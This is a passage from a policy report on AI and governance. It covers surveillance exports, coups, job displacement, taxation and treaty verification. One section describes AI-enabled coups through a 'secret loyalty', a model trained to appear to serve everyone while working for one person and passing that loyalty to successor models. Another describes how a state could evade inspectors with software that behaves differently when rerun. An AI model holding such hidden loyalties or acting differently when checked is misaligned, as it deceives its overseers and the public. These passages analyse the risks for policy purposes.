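The police contracts also helped the industry. Within two years of its first contract following unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Some of the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

### Who buys surveillance technology, and from whom

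In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021, mostly by searching company websites and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215. The table gives averages for the countries with the 100 largest economies, and the figures for other exporters were found by subtraction.

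| Surveillance AI deals per importing country, by exporter | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All others | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Democracies buy more surveillance AI in total, partly because they are richer. After adjusting for wealth and distance, and comparing with trade in other advanced technologies, the study finds that China is about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. It finds no such difference for American exports.

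Weak democracies and autocracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and their elections became less fair around the same time. This suggests that some governments buy the technology to suppress opposition, but it doesn't show that the technology damaged the elections, because a ruler who was already cracking down might buy cameras and harass the opposition for the same reason. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Uganda's government used Huawei's facial recognition against its opponents after protests and was looking into linking the system to tax and immigration records.

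About three quarters of the deals in the right-hand column came from countries other than China. Germany was the second-largest exporter of "smart city" systems, which combine cameras and other sensors across a town. The data include sales to private buyers and sales for ordinary crime-fighting, so many of them may be harmless. But democracies that want to restrict the trade could start with their own companies.

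### AI-enabled coups

AI could also help someone overthrow a democracy. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking. A small group, or even one person, might use such systems to seize power without the broad support that a coup needs today. According to a summary of the paper, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

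Davidson described three routes in an interview, Wiblin (2025), in *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*:

- **Military coup.** Someone takes control of the AI and robots that an existing army has come to depend on.
- **Self-built force.** A private group builds its own AI-controlled armed forces.
- **Autocratisation.** An elected leader uses AI to dismantle the courts, legislature and other checks on his power.

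All three become easier if AI obeys one person instead of the law. The most worrying case is a secret loyalty, where a developer trains a model to appear to serve everyone while working for one person. If that model then helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies set rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. Developers could also train AI to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection that human soldiers and officials provide.

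This is a forecast, and nobody has attempted such a coup. Armies still consist mostly of people. The three leading American companies have nearly equal AI capabilities, so none has the exclusive access to superior AI that would help a plotter most. But self-improving AI could change that quickly, and countries would need safeguards in place before their armies came to rely on machines.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

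A dispute in the United States has tested how far an AI supplier can limit a government's use of its models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the defence department in July 2025. It later sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted access for all lawful purposes, and the talks failed. It then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on military work, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

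The department used two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against the department and called its action retaliation, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding that the department had sufficient grounds to consider reliance on Claude a national security risk.

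On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition still appeared to be undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

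The department has a reasonable democratic argument that voters elect the government and Congress writes the surveillance laws, while nobody elected Anthropic. But legislators wrote many of those laws before AI could analyse data about everyone. For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. When officers had to read such records themselves, they could follow only a few people, but AI could turn the same lawful purchases into a file on almost everybody.

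A company's refusal is also a fragile safeguard, because the government can punish the company and buy from a competitor. Following the advice to use several suppliers would make it harder for one company to hide a secret loyalty in a critical system, but would also make it easier for a government to replace a company that refuses. A law that limited what agencies may do with AI would bind them whichever supplier they chose.

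### Failures, blind spots and resistance

Surveillance systems often work less well than governments claim. *Global AI Ethics* (2019), citing The New York Times, reports that Chinese police officers' smart glasses could identify only people who stood still for several seconds, and that billboards shaming jaywalkers relied on people to sort through photographs. In London, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed police trials of live facial recognition and could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. These examples are old, and facial recognition has improved a great deal since. Exaggerated claims can also frighten people into obedience for as long as they believe them.

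China's surveillance has not stopped people protesting. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Xinjiang's capital, crowds in many cities demonstrated against the government's Covid restrictions, and within two weeks the government had dropped most of them. Police then used phone records and cameras to trace participants. Freedom House, an American research group, counted 937 protests and similar events in China in the third quarter of 2024, 27 percent more than a year earlier. Most protests concern wages, housing or land, and stay local. AI may be better at keeping local protests from combining, or at helping police punish participants later, than at preventing protests altogether.

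Rulers also have trouble learning what their subjects think, because frightened people hide their opinions. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI can make this worse. A model trained on censored speech reflects what people dare to say, and a ruler who trusts it may mistake silence for contentment. China's rules on training data seem to aggravate the problem, though security agencies could exempt their own models. The argument applies much more to judging public opinion than to finding a known dissident, because facial recognition doesn't depend on people revealing their opinions.

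Citizens can use the technology too. During the 2020 protests in Belarus, a developer demonstrated software that identified masked riot police from the visible parts of their faces. Courts have also sometimes stopped governments. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down a system for detecting welfare fraud, and the English Court of Appeal ruled that police in South Wales had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for.

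Such rulings work only if governments obey them, so the independence of the courts may matter more than the quality of the surveillance software. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, apparently identified him with facial recognition, and arrested him in the metro a few days later. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in July 2023, but by then Russia had left the court's jurisdiction. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites a later report that the metro's facial recognition was spreading to other Russian regions.

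### What existing rules cover

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written the first binding treaty on AI and human rights. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI, and to give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it. A year after it opened, fewer than five had done so.

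The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. This is a large gap, because governments usually justify political surveillance on grounds of national security. The treaty has no court of its own and relies on its members to report and discuss what they have done.

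The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Since February 2025 it has banned several uses of AI outright, including:

- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage;
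- sorting people by their faces or other biometric data to infer their race, politics or religion.

Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. They normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first. The Act is less strict about searching recorded footage afterwards, which is how police in Moscow and China traced many protesters. It also exempts national security, and it doesn't stop European companies from selling banned systems abroad.

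Export controls are meant to restrict such sales. Under a 2021 regulation, EU companies may need a licence to export surveillance technology that could help with repression, but the rule covers only tools designed for covert surveillance, so companies can dispute whether it applies to openly mounted cameras. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate their export controls, is voluntary and works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block changes. China and Israel, both large exporters of surveillance technology, are not members.

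In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations that it linked to repression in Xinjiang, including iFlyTek, a speech recognition company. Six years later, Ryan and colleagues found that iFlyTek was a major supplier of language models to China's police, courts and prisons. The restrictions may have slowed the company or raised its costs, but they did not stop it from supplying these institutions.

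Export controls can do little to keep governments from getting open-weight language models, which they could adapt to read their citizens' messages. The controls can do more to restrict access to complete systems, which need equipment, installation and repairs, and to the largest collections of chips.

### Why the governments of most concern stay outside

Arms control appeals to rulers because each side gains when the other holds back, but rulers would gain nothing from a similar agreement to give up mass surveillance. Their citizens would gain, but they don't take part in the negotiations. China and Russia also treat outside criticism of their policing as interference in their internal affairs. Checking compliance would mean letting foreigners inspect police databases, which democracies would dislike too. A world body strong enough to force inspections would bring the danger Caplan describes,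 a tyranny with no other states outside its control.

Signing a treaty would not necessarily change much. China ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1988 and has faced persistent reports of torture since. It signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it.

An AI safety agreement that leaves "safety" undefined could help a repressive government. Ryan and colleagues explain that in Chinese regulation, safe AI must support "core socialist values" and the stability of the state. The government could therefore present censorship as compliance with the agreement. Negotiators can avoid this by naming the dangers they mean, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

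International rules are more likely to work in countries between secure democracy and settled dictatorship. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons found that human rights treaties made the most difference in such countries, where courts and campaigners had enough freedom and enough reason to use them. Weak democracies are also among the buyers of surveillance AI in the export study. A treaty could give their judges grounds to block a new surveillance system before a future ruler inherited it. Rich democracies could also require similar safeguards whenever they sold or funded such a system.

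### How to tell whether AI makes dictatorships last

Reducing unrest may not prolong a regime. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two thirds, and popular uprisings removed 32. *AI-tocracy* measures public protest, so it doesn't address removal by insiders, the most common threat. AI might help a ruler watch his generals, or it might give whoever runs the surveillance system the best means of replacing him. Researchers could compare how often coups occur before and after rulers acquire such systems, but coups are so rare that collecting enough data might take decades.

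The weather study is easier to repeat, and its data end before language models were widely used. A newer version should count protests from a source that doesn't depend on news reports, such as videos collected outside China, in case better censorship makes unrest look rarer than it is. Researchers could also study sudden breaks in supply, such as when a vendor withdraws from a country or sanctions cut off repairs. If protests then grew more than in similar countries nearby, the technology had probably been suppressing them.

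Staffing is another sign of whether AI is replacing the people dictatorships need to keep control. Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, but Xinjiang's government recruited heavily alongside its platform. Replacement would be apparent if dictatorships began to keep control with much smaller police forces and armies. The clearest evidence would come from a crisis like the one in Leipzig, if police or soldiers refused to act and the government survived because machines did their work. No government is known to have survived this way.

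## Will AI displace workers on a scale that needs international action?

AI that can do the work of censors and police officers can also do the work of bookkeepers and programmers. People who want governments to deal with job loss together usually claim that AI will take over much of the work people are now paid to do, that it will do so faster than those people can find other jobs, and that governments can't cope with the result alone. Any of these claims could be true without the others. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, but the change took generations and didn't require a treaty. A country could also lose many jobs quickly and still be rich enough to support everyone affected.

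### The American jobs figures

The United States has had no wave of AI layoffs so far. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, but this is less encouraging than it sounds, because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 people that month and employers cut 6,000 jobs overall (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Employers are doing little hiring or firing. They laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1 percent of payrolls, which is low by historical standards (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

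Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, a tiny share of all layoffs. The count misses jobs that companies never advertised and people they didn't replace. It may also include layoffs that managers blamed on AI because that sounded better than blaming falling sales. Goldman's broader estimate in June was that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by a net 11,000 jobs or so a month.

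Goldman also estimates that construction connected with data centres has added 319,000 jobs above the normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the earlier figure from this one would not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs, because the earlier figure is a count of announcements and this one is an estimate of growth above a trend. The building work also ends when the data centres open, and few laid-off graphic designers can become electricians.

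### Young workers

The best evidence of displacement concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could plausibly do.

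Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. In July 2025, the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied grew by about 6 percent.

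Firms mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, with no similar pattern where they use it as an assistant. This makes AI a more likely explanation than rising interest rates, since there is no obvious reason why higher rates would affect the two groups of occupations differently.

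Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and some of their own checks weaken the case. The most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so about 13 points of their later decline was a return to normal, although they then fell about 17 points further. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 points to 9, but this may remove part of the real effect, since AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Perhaps most worrying, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's national survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

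The Budget Lab at Yale has looked for displacement across the whole economy. It tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing, because large-scale automation should leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk (Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*). Early in 2026 the lab called anxiety about AI's effects on jobs "largely speculative", Fortune (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's October update again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment.

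A measure this broad could easily miss a problem confined to beginners. In the payroll records, the decline in exposed occupations reduced employment among 22- to 25-year-olds by about 6 percent, but they make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the loss is under 0.6 percent of all jobs. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. But official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so neither group includes graduates who have never had one.

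### A test in Denmark

The American payroll study doesn't record which firms use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, have that information for Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared changes in pay and hours for workers who used chatbots with those for similar workers who didn't.

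Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. The work itself had changed more, with 85 percent of users spending the time they saved on other tasks and some taking on new duties, such as checking what the AI had written.

Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but firms that encouraged chatbots did not account for the decline. This seriously weakens the view that AI caused the American gap, though it may not refute it. If an accounting firm with chatbots takes customers from one without them, the jobs disappear at the second firm. Some firms might also stop hiring beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon. And the Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own.

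### The graduates of 2026

Two more recent American studies seem to disagree about new graduates. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measured how exposed each college subject is to AI from the jobs its earlier graduates took. The Census Bureau's September 2026 summary of the paper reports that, among the most exposed new graduates, employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

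*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. It found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change this result.

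Both results could be right, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed but earns less, and an average over all graduates hides differences between subjects. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that the household survey is much smaller than the payroll data, so it provides little information about narrow age groups in particular occupations. The article also cites a study in which job advertisements for exposed occupations began falling in 2022, which suggests that something besides AI was already contributing to the decline.

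Beginners in occupations exposed to AI are probably having a harder time, then, and AI is plausibly part of the reason. None of these studies supports the claim that AI is already displacing workers in general.

### How fast could it happen?

In May 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That period has not ended, but there has been little movement in that direction so far. Goldman's economists expect the larger losses to come later. They estimate that AI could displace up to 9 percent of American workers and think much of this will happen in recessions. Routine jobs such as clerk and machine operator likewise lost share of employment in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not regain it.

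How quickly the jobs are lost matters as much as how many are lost. Nine percent of roughly 160 million American jobs is about 14 million. Losing them over ten years would add about 120,000 layoffs a month to the present 1.6 million, an increase of 7 or 8 percent. Losing them over two years would add 600,000 a month, an increase of more than a third, and in a recession those workers would find few vacancies. Even now, when the job market is calm, displaced workers are taking about five weeks longer to find a job, and those aged 35 and over are suffering most, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

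There are also reasons to expect delay. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, thinks managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having people to boss around and someone to share the blame. He is probably partly right, but companies can least afford to keep staff for such reasons during a recession.

### How automation can raise or lower wages

The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argued in 2025 that the effect of automation on pay depends on whether machines take over a job's expert tasks or its easy ones.

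Suppose 100 bookkeepers each work 40 hours a week at $30 an hour. Each account takes eight hours, six for entering figures and two for advising the client, so together they handle 500 accounts a week at $240 each. Assume AI costs nothing and customers always spend $120,000 a week in total, buying more when the price falls.

| Task that AI takes over | Human hours per account | Hourly pay | Price per account | Accounts per week | Jobs |
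|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | $30 | $240 | 500 | 100 |
| Entering figures | 2 | $60 | $120 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Advising clients | 6 | $15 | $90 | 1,333 | 200 |

If AI enters the figures, the bookkeepers' only remaining work is giving advice. Suppose half of them are experienced enough to do that all day. Those 50 share the $120,000 and earn twice as much as before, while the other 50 lose their jobs. If AI gives the advice instead, anybody can do the remaining work. Newcomers join until pay falls to $15, the rate for simple office work in this example, and the number of jobs doubles.

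The result also depends on demand. If customers wanted only 500 accounts however cheap bookkeeping became, automating the entry of figures would leave work for just 25 people. The payroll evidence looks most like the case where AI enters the figures, since employment has fallen among beginners but not experienced workers. But base pay has hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that opposite effects may be cancelling out, or that employers are slow to adjust wages.

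If AI can do nearly all tasks, people will have no expert work left that could become more valuable. Employers have little reason to pay a person more for a task than a machine costs, so the price of AI limits wages. If a machine does an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $2, a bookkeeper who wants $15 has to offer something extra, such as human company or legal responsibility.

Some economists reply that people would still have work, because computing power is limited and its owners would reserve it for the most valuable tasks. This follows from the principle of comparative advantage, which guarantees that people would have something useful to do, but not that it would pay enough to live on. Total output would be very large, but most of the income would go to the machines' owners, so everyone else would depend on what governments could tax and redistribute.

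### Taxing profits that can move

Governments in rich countries collect about half of their revenue from income tax and social contributions, mostly on wages, and only about an eighth from company profits. If income shifted from wages to profits, they would need to tax profits much more heavily to raise the same revenue. But the average company tax rate around the world fell from about 40 percent in 1980 to about 24 percent in recent years, partly because countries were competing for investment. In *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2022), Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinational companies moved 36 percent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015.

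Dafoe's question about whether AI capital could flee can be partly answered: an AI company's profits can move abroad even if its data centres can't. Much of the company's value lies in software, and it can assign the rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country.

A government acting alone can still tax sales, because customers can't easily move to a tax haven. Several countries already charge large technology companies a few percent of their local revenue. Politics may be the bigger obstacle. Canada dropped such a tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

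The claim that governments can't cope alone is weakest for the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies and can tax their owners. If it fails to support displaced workers, the reason will be domestic politics. The claim is much stronger for a country whose residents lose work to American AI, whose government collects little tax from the companies that sell it, and which can't risk a trade dispute with the United States.

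### Countries that sell cheap labour

Poorer countries have often grown richer by doing work for less than rich countries could. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), an International Monetary Fund working paper, models what happens when "robots", a term it uses for automation in general, become more productive in a world with one rich and one poor region. The poor region can fall behind in three ways:

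- Wages are higher in the rich region, so its firms already use more robots and gain more when robots improve.
- Robots and the buildings and equipment that go with them become a better investment there, so money flows out of the poor region for a time.
- The poor region specialises in goods that need a lot of unskilled labour. If robots replace that labour, the price of those goods falls, and the region earns less for what it exports.

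The price effect can leave the poor region worse off in absolute terms. But the paper predates ChatGPT, and its last mechanism assumes that machines replace unskilled workers while helping skilled ones. Language models are better at office work than at manual labor. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, estimated in 2025 that generative AI could affect about 34 percent of jobs in high-income countries and 11 percent in low-income ones.

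Middle-income countries may be more vulnerable than the poorest. Nearly two million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs. Language models do this sort of work well, and foreign customers can cancel it at the end of a contract. Poor countries could also gain, since a good medical model helps a clinic with no doctor more than a hospital full of specialists. No evidence on these countries is yet as detailed as the American or Danish studies, so the divergence remains a well-argued possibility.

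### Rulers who no longer need workers

A government that could tax AI profits might not want to share them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes a view close to Dafoe's, that states have looked after people partly because they needed them. It argues that AI could remove that need without a coup. Each step could look sensible, as when a company automates because its competitors have, or a ministry automates to save money.

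*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this future with the "resource curse" of oil states. Rulers who can fund the state from oil need neither their subjects' taxes nor much of their labour, so they have less reason to educate them or give them a say in government. Kuwait's citizens, for example, pay no income tax and receive generous benefits, but the emir suspended their parliament in 2024. Drago and Laine fear that revenue from AI would have the same effect.

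Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries more authoritarian. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries from 1800 to 2006 and found no sign that dependence on oil and minerals had this effect. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the effect appeared only from the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and began to receive the money directly. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger from AI depends on who controls the revenue. A state that owned the only frontier laboratory would resemble an oil state much more than one that taxed several private companies, so nationalising AI for safety's sake could increase the risk of authoritarianism.

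Two examples suggest that people can keep political power without being economically necessary, provided they already have the vote. Norway, the example usually given, was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. Pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians still compete for their support. The reply is that votes count only while officials and soldiers respect the result, and AI might replace those people too.

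The argument also depends on AI replacing most workers, which is far beyond anything in the current data. A treaty would do little about this directly, because the main protections are a country's own courts, elections and widely spread ownership. But international rivalry could make those protections harder to keep, because a country that kept human officials and soldiers for political reasons might fear falling behind one that didn't.

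### Remedies and who has to agree to them

| Remedy | Who has to agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance and income support | One country's legislature | Helps only people in that country |
| Minimum tax on profits | Most countries with large companies or large markets | American companies are exempt from its main enforcement rules |
| Windfall clause | The company that signs it | Pays nothing unless profits become enormous |
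| ILO labour standards | Delegates of governments, employers and workers, then each country separately | Bind only countries that ratify them, and raise no money |

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes national measures that grow with the problem. Governments would begin by collecting better statistics, then pay for retraining, give tax breaks to employers who avoid layoffs, and offer wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. A policy that covered half the loss would pay $10,000 a year to someone whose salary fell from $60,000 to $40,000. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments would provide long-term income support, such as a universal basic income, funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

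Wage insurance rewards people for going back to work, but it doesn't help someone who can't find a job at any wage. Tax breaks for keeping staff would partly go to companies that had no plans to dismiss anyone. Amodei accepts such inefficiencies because he expects AI to make the economy grow fast enough to pay for them. His plans for pacing AI development would also give workers longer to adjust.

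**A shared minimum tax.** In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits wherever they report them. If a company books $10 billion in a country that charges 5 percent, its home government can collect the missing 10 percent, or $1 billion. If it doesn't, other countries where the company operates can, so the company gains nothing from the lower rate. In January 2026, after American threats of retaliation, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups based in the United States from both rules, although a country can still top up the tax on profits reported within its own borders. The agreement shows that governments can limit tax competition, but it is now weakest for the United States, where nearly all the frontier AI companies are based. Even without the exemption, much of the extra revenue would go to rich countries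 with many company headquarters, and little to the Philippines.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which Dafoe helped to write, proposes a measure that needs no agreement between governments. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1 percent of the world's output. That is now about $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned. If a company made $2 trillion and had promised half of everything above the threshold, it would owe $400 billion, or about $50 for each person in the world. Companies might sign because the promise costs them nothing today. But profits that large are so remote that the clause is a poor answer to ordinary job losses, and it might be hard to make a company that rich keep its promise.

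The ILO could set labour standards on notice, consultation and the use of AI to manage staff. A convention it adopted in 1982 already requires employers to consult workers' representatives before dismissing people for technological reasons, but only about three dozen countries have ratified it, and the United States and China are not among them. Common standards could discourage countries from weakening worker protection to attract business, but they can't replace lost income. The UN's AI panel and Dialogue can't replace it either, because they have no money to distribute.

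Income support for American or European workers can therefore start without a treaty. International agreement matters most for taxing profits that companies can shift between countries, and for sending some of the money to poorer countries, which get little from any existing scheme.

### Data that would settle the matter

American labour statistics are badly suited to detecting AI's effects. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that unemployment and benefit claims also respond to disasters, downturns and the seasons. The most useful step would be to repeat the Danish study with American data from 2026. The Census Bureau already asks businesses whether they use AI, and 25 percent of workplaces now do. If it linked the answers to payroll records, researchers could see whether firms hired fewer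 beginners soon after they or their competitors adopted AI. If hiring fell just as much in industries that hardly use AI, the cause would be something other than AI.

In the next age group, 26- to 30-year-olds, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 5 points in June 2026, too small to be sure it was real. That gap should widen if AI is taking over more experienced work. If Goldman's prediction about speed is right, employers will cut exposed jobs faster than others in the next recession and not refill them in the recovery.

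The case for international action depends mainly on where AI companies' customers live, where the companies report their profits and where they pay tax. Large multinationals already give tax authorities a breakdown by country, but most of it is confidential. Governments could publish it alongside employment and export figures for countries such as the Philippines. If outsourced office work there shrank while the AI companies replacing it paid almost no local tax, poorer countries would have a strong case that they could not manage alone.

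## Can rival states verify and enforce a limit on AI?

A single violation could defeat a limit on advanced AI, whereas a minimum tax still raises money if a few companies cheat. One hidden AI project could overtake every country that complied, or cause the accident they had all agreed to avoid. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that American officials have in the past called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if they were confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. Under this standard, inspectors can miss small violations as long as they find the important ones early.

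### Finding the chips

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check both that the computing a country declares is what the country says it is and that the country has no other large stock of computing.

Inspectors could probably find undeclared computing more easily by tracking chips than by searching for data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends this approach because rogue data centres would be difficult to detect. Only a handful of companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory and ask its owner to account for it afterwards. Existing chips would be harder to account for. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,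 reports an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Inspectors would therefore have to start with an incomplete list of chips.

Feldgoise and two colleagues compared several ways to check a chip's location, including video calls, posting chips in for inspection, and satellite positioning. They concluded that only physical inspections and "ping" checks are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and ping checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical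 inspections in all of them.

The American chip industry has disagreed about whether location checks on chips are practical. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills before Congress, would require some form of location check. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to run its location software, which already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

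Location checks work well enough to use, at least on chips owned by companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. A treaty would also need them on Chinese-made chips in China and American chips in the United States, and each government would have to trust the other's equipment. Location checks also can't determine what a chip is being used for.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Suppose a company says that it spent a month using 20,000 chips to answer customers' questions. It could keep a detailed log of the work, and inspectors could pick a few pieces at random and run them again on a small set of computers that both governments trust. If the results match, the company did that work. Power meters would show roughly how much computing the whole data centre had done, so inspectors could check whether the declared work accounted for all of it. They could also tap the cables between chips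 and compare the traffic with the company's account.

A state determined to cheat could get around this, for example by writing software that behaves differently when inspectors rerun it, or by declaring a deliberately inefficient program that seems to need every chip and using the spare capacity for something else. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible countermeasure to every method of cheating they identified, but many of these countermeasures have yet to be built and tested.

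Small errors in counting chips also matter. If inspectors could account for only 95 percent of the chips in a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the other 5,000 could reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in two and a half days, on Scher and colleagues' figures. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for larger projects, which use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the treaty's limit. Even if all the methods worked as planned, they might not be precise enough to enforce that limit.

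| Method | What it can show | Readiness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner says | In use on some Nvidia chips | Chips outside the scheme, and what any chip is doing |
| Security features inside chips | Which programs a chip ran | Partly built, but needs designs that both sides have examined | Back doors left by the manufacturer |
| Taps on cables between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Needs development | Work disguised as something permitted |
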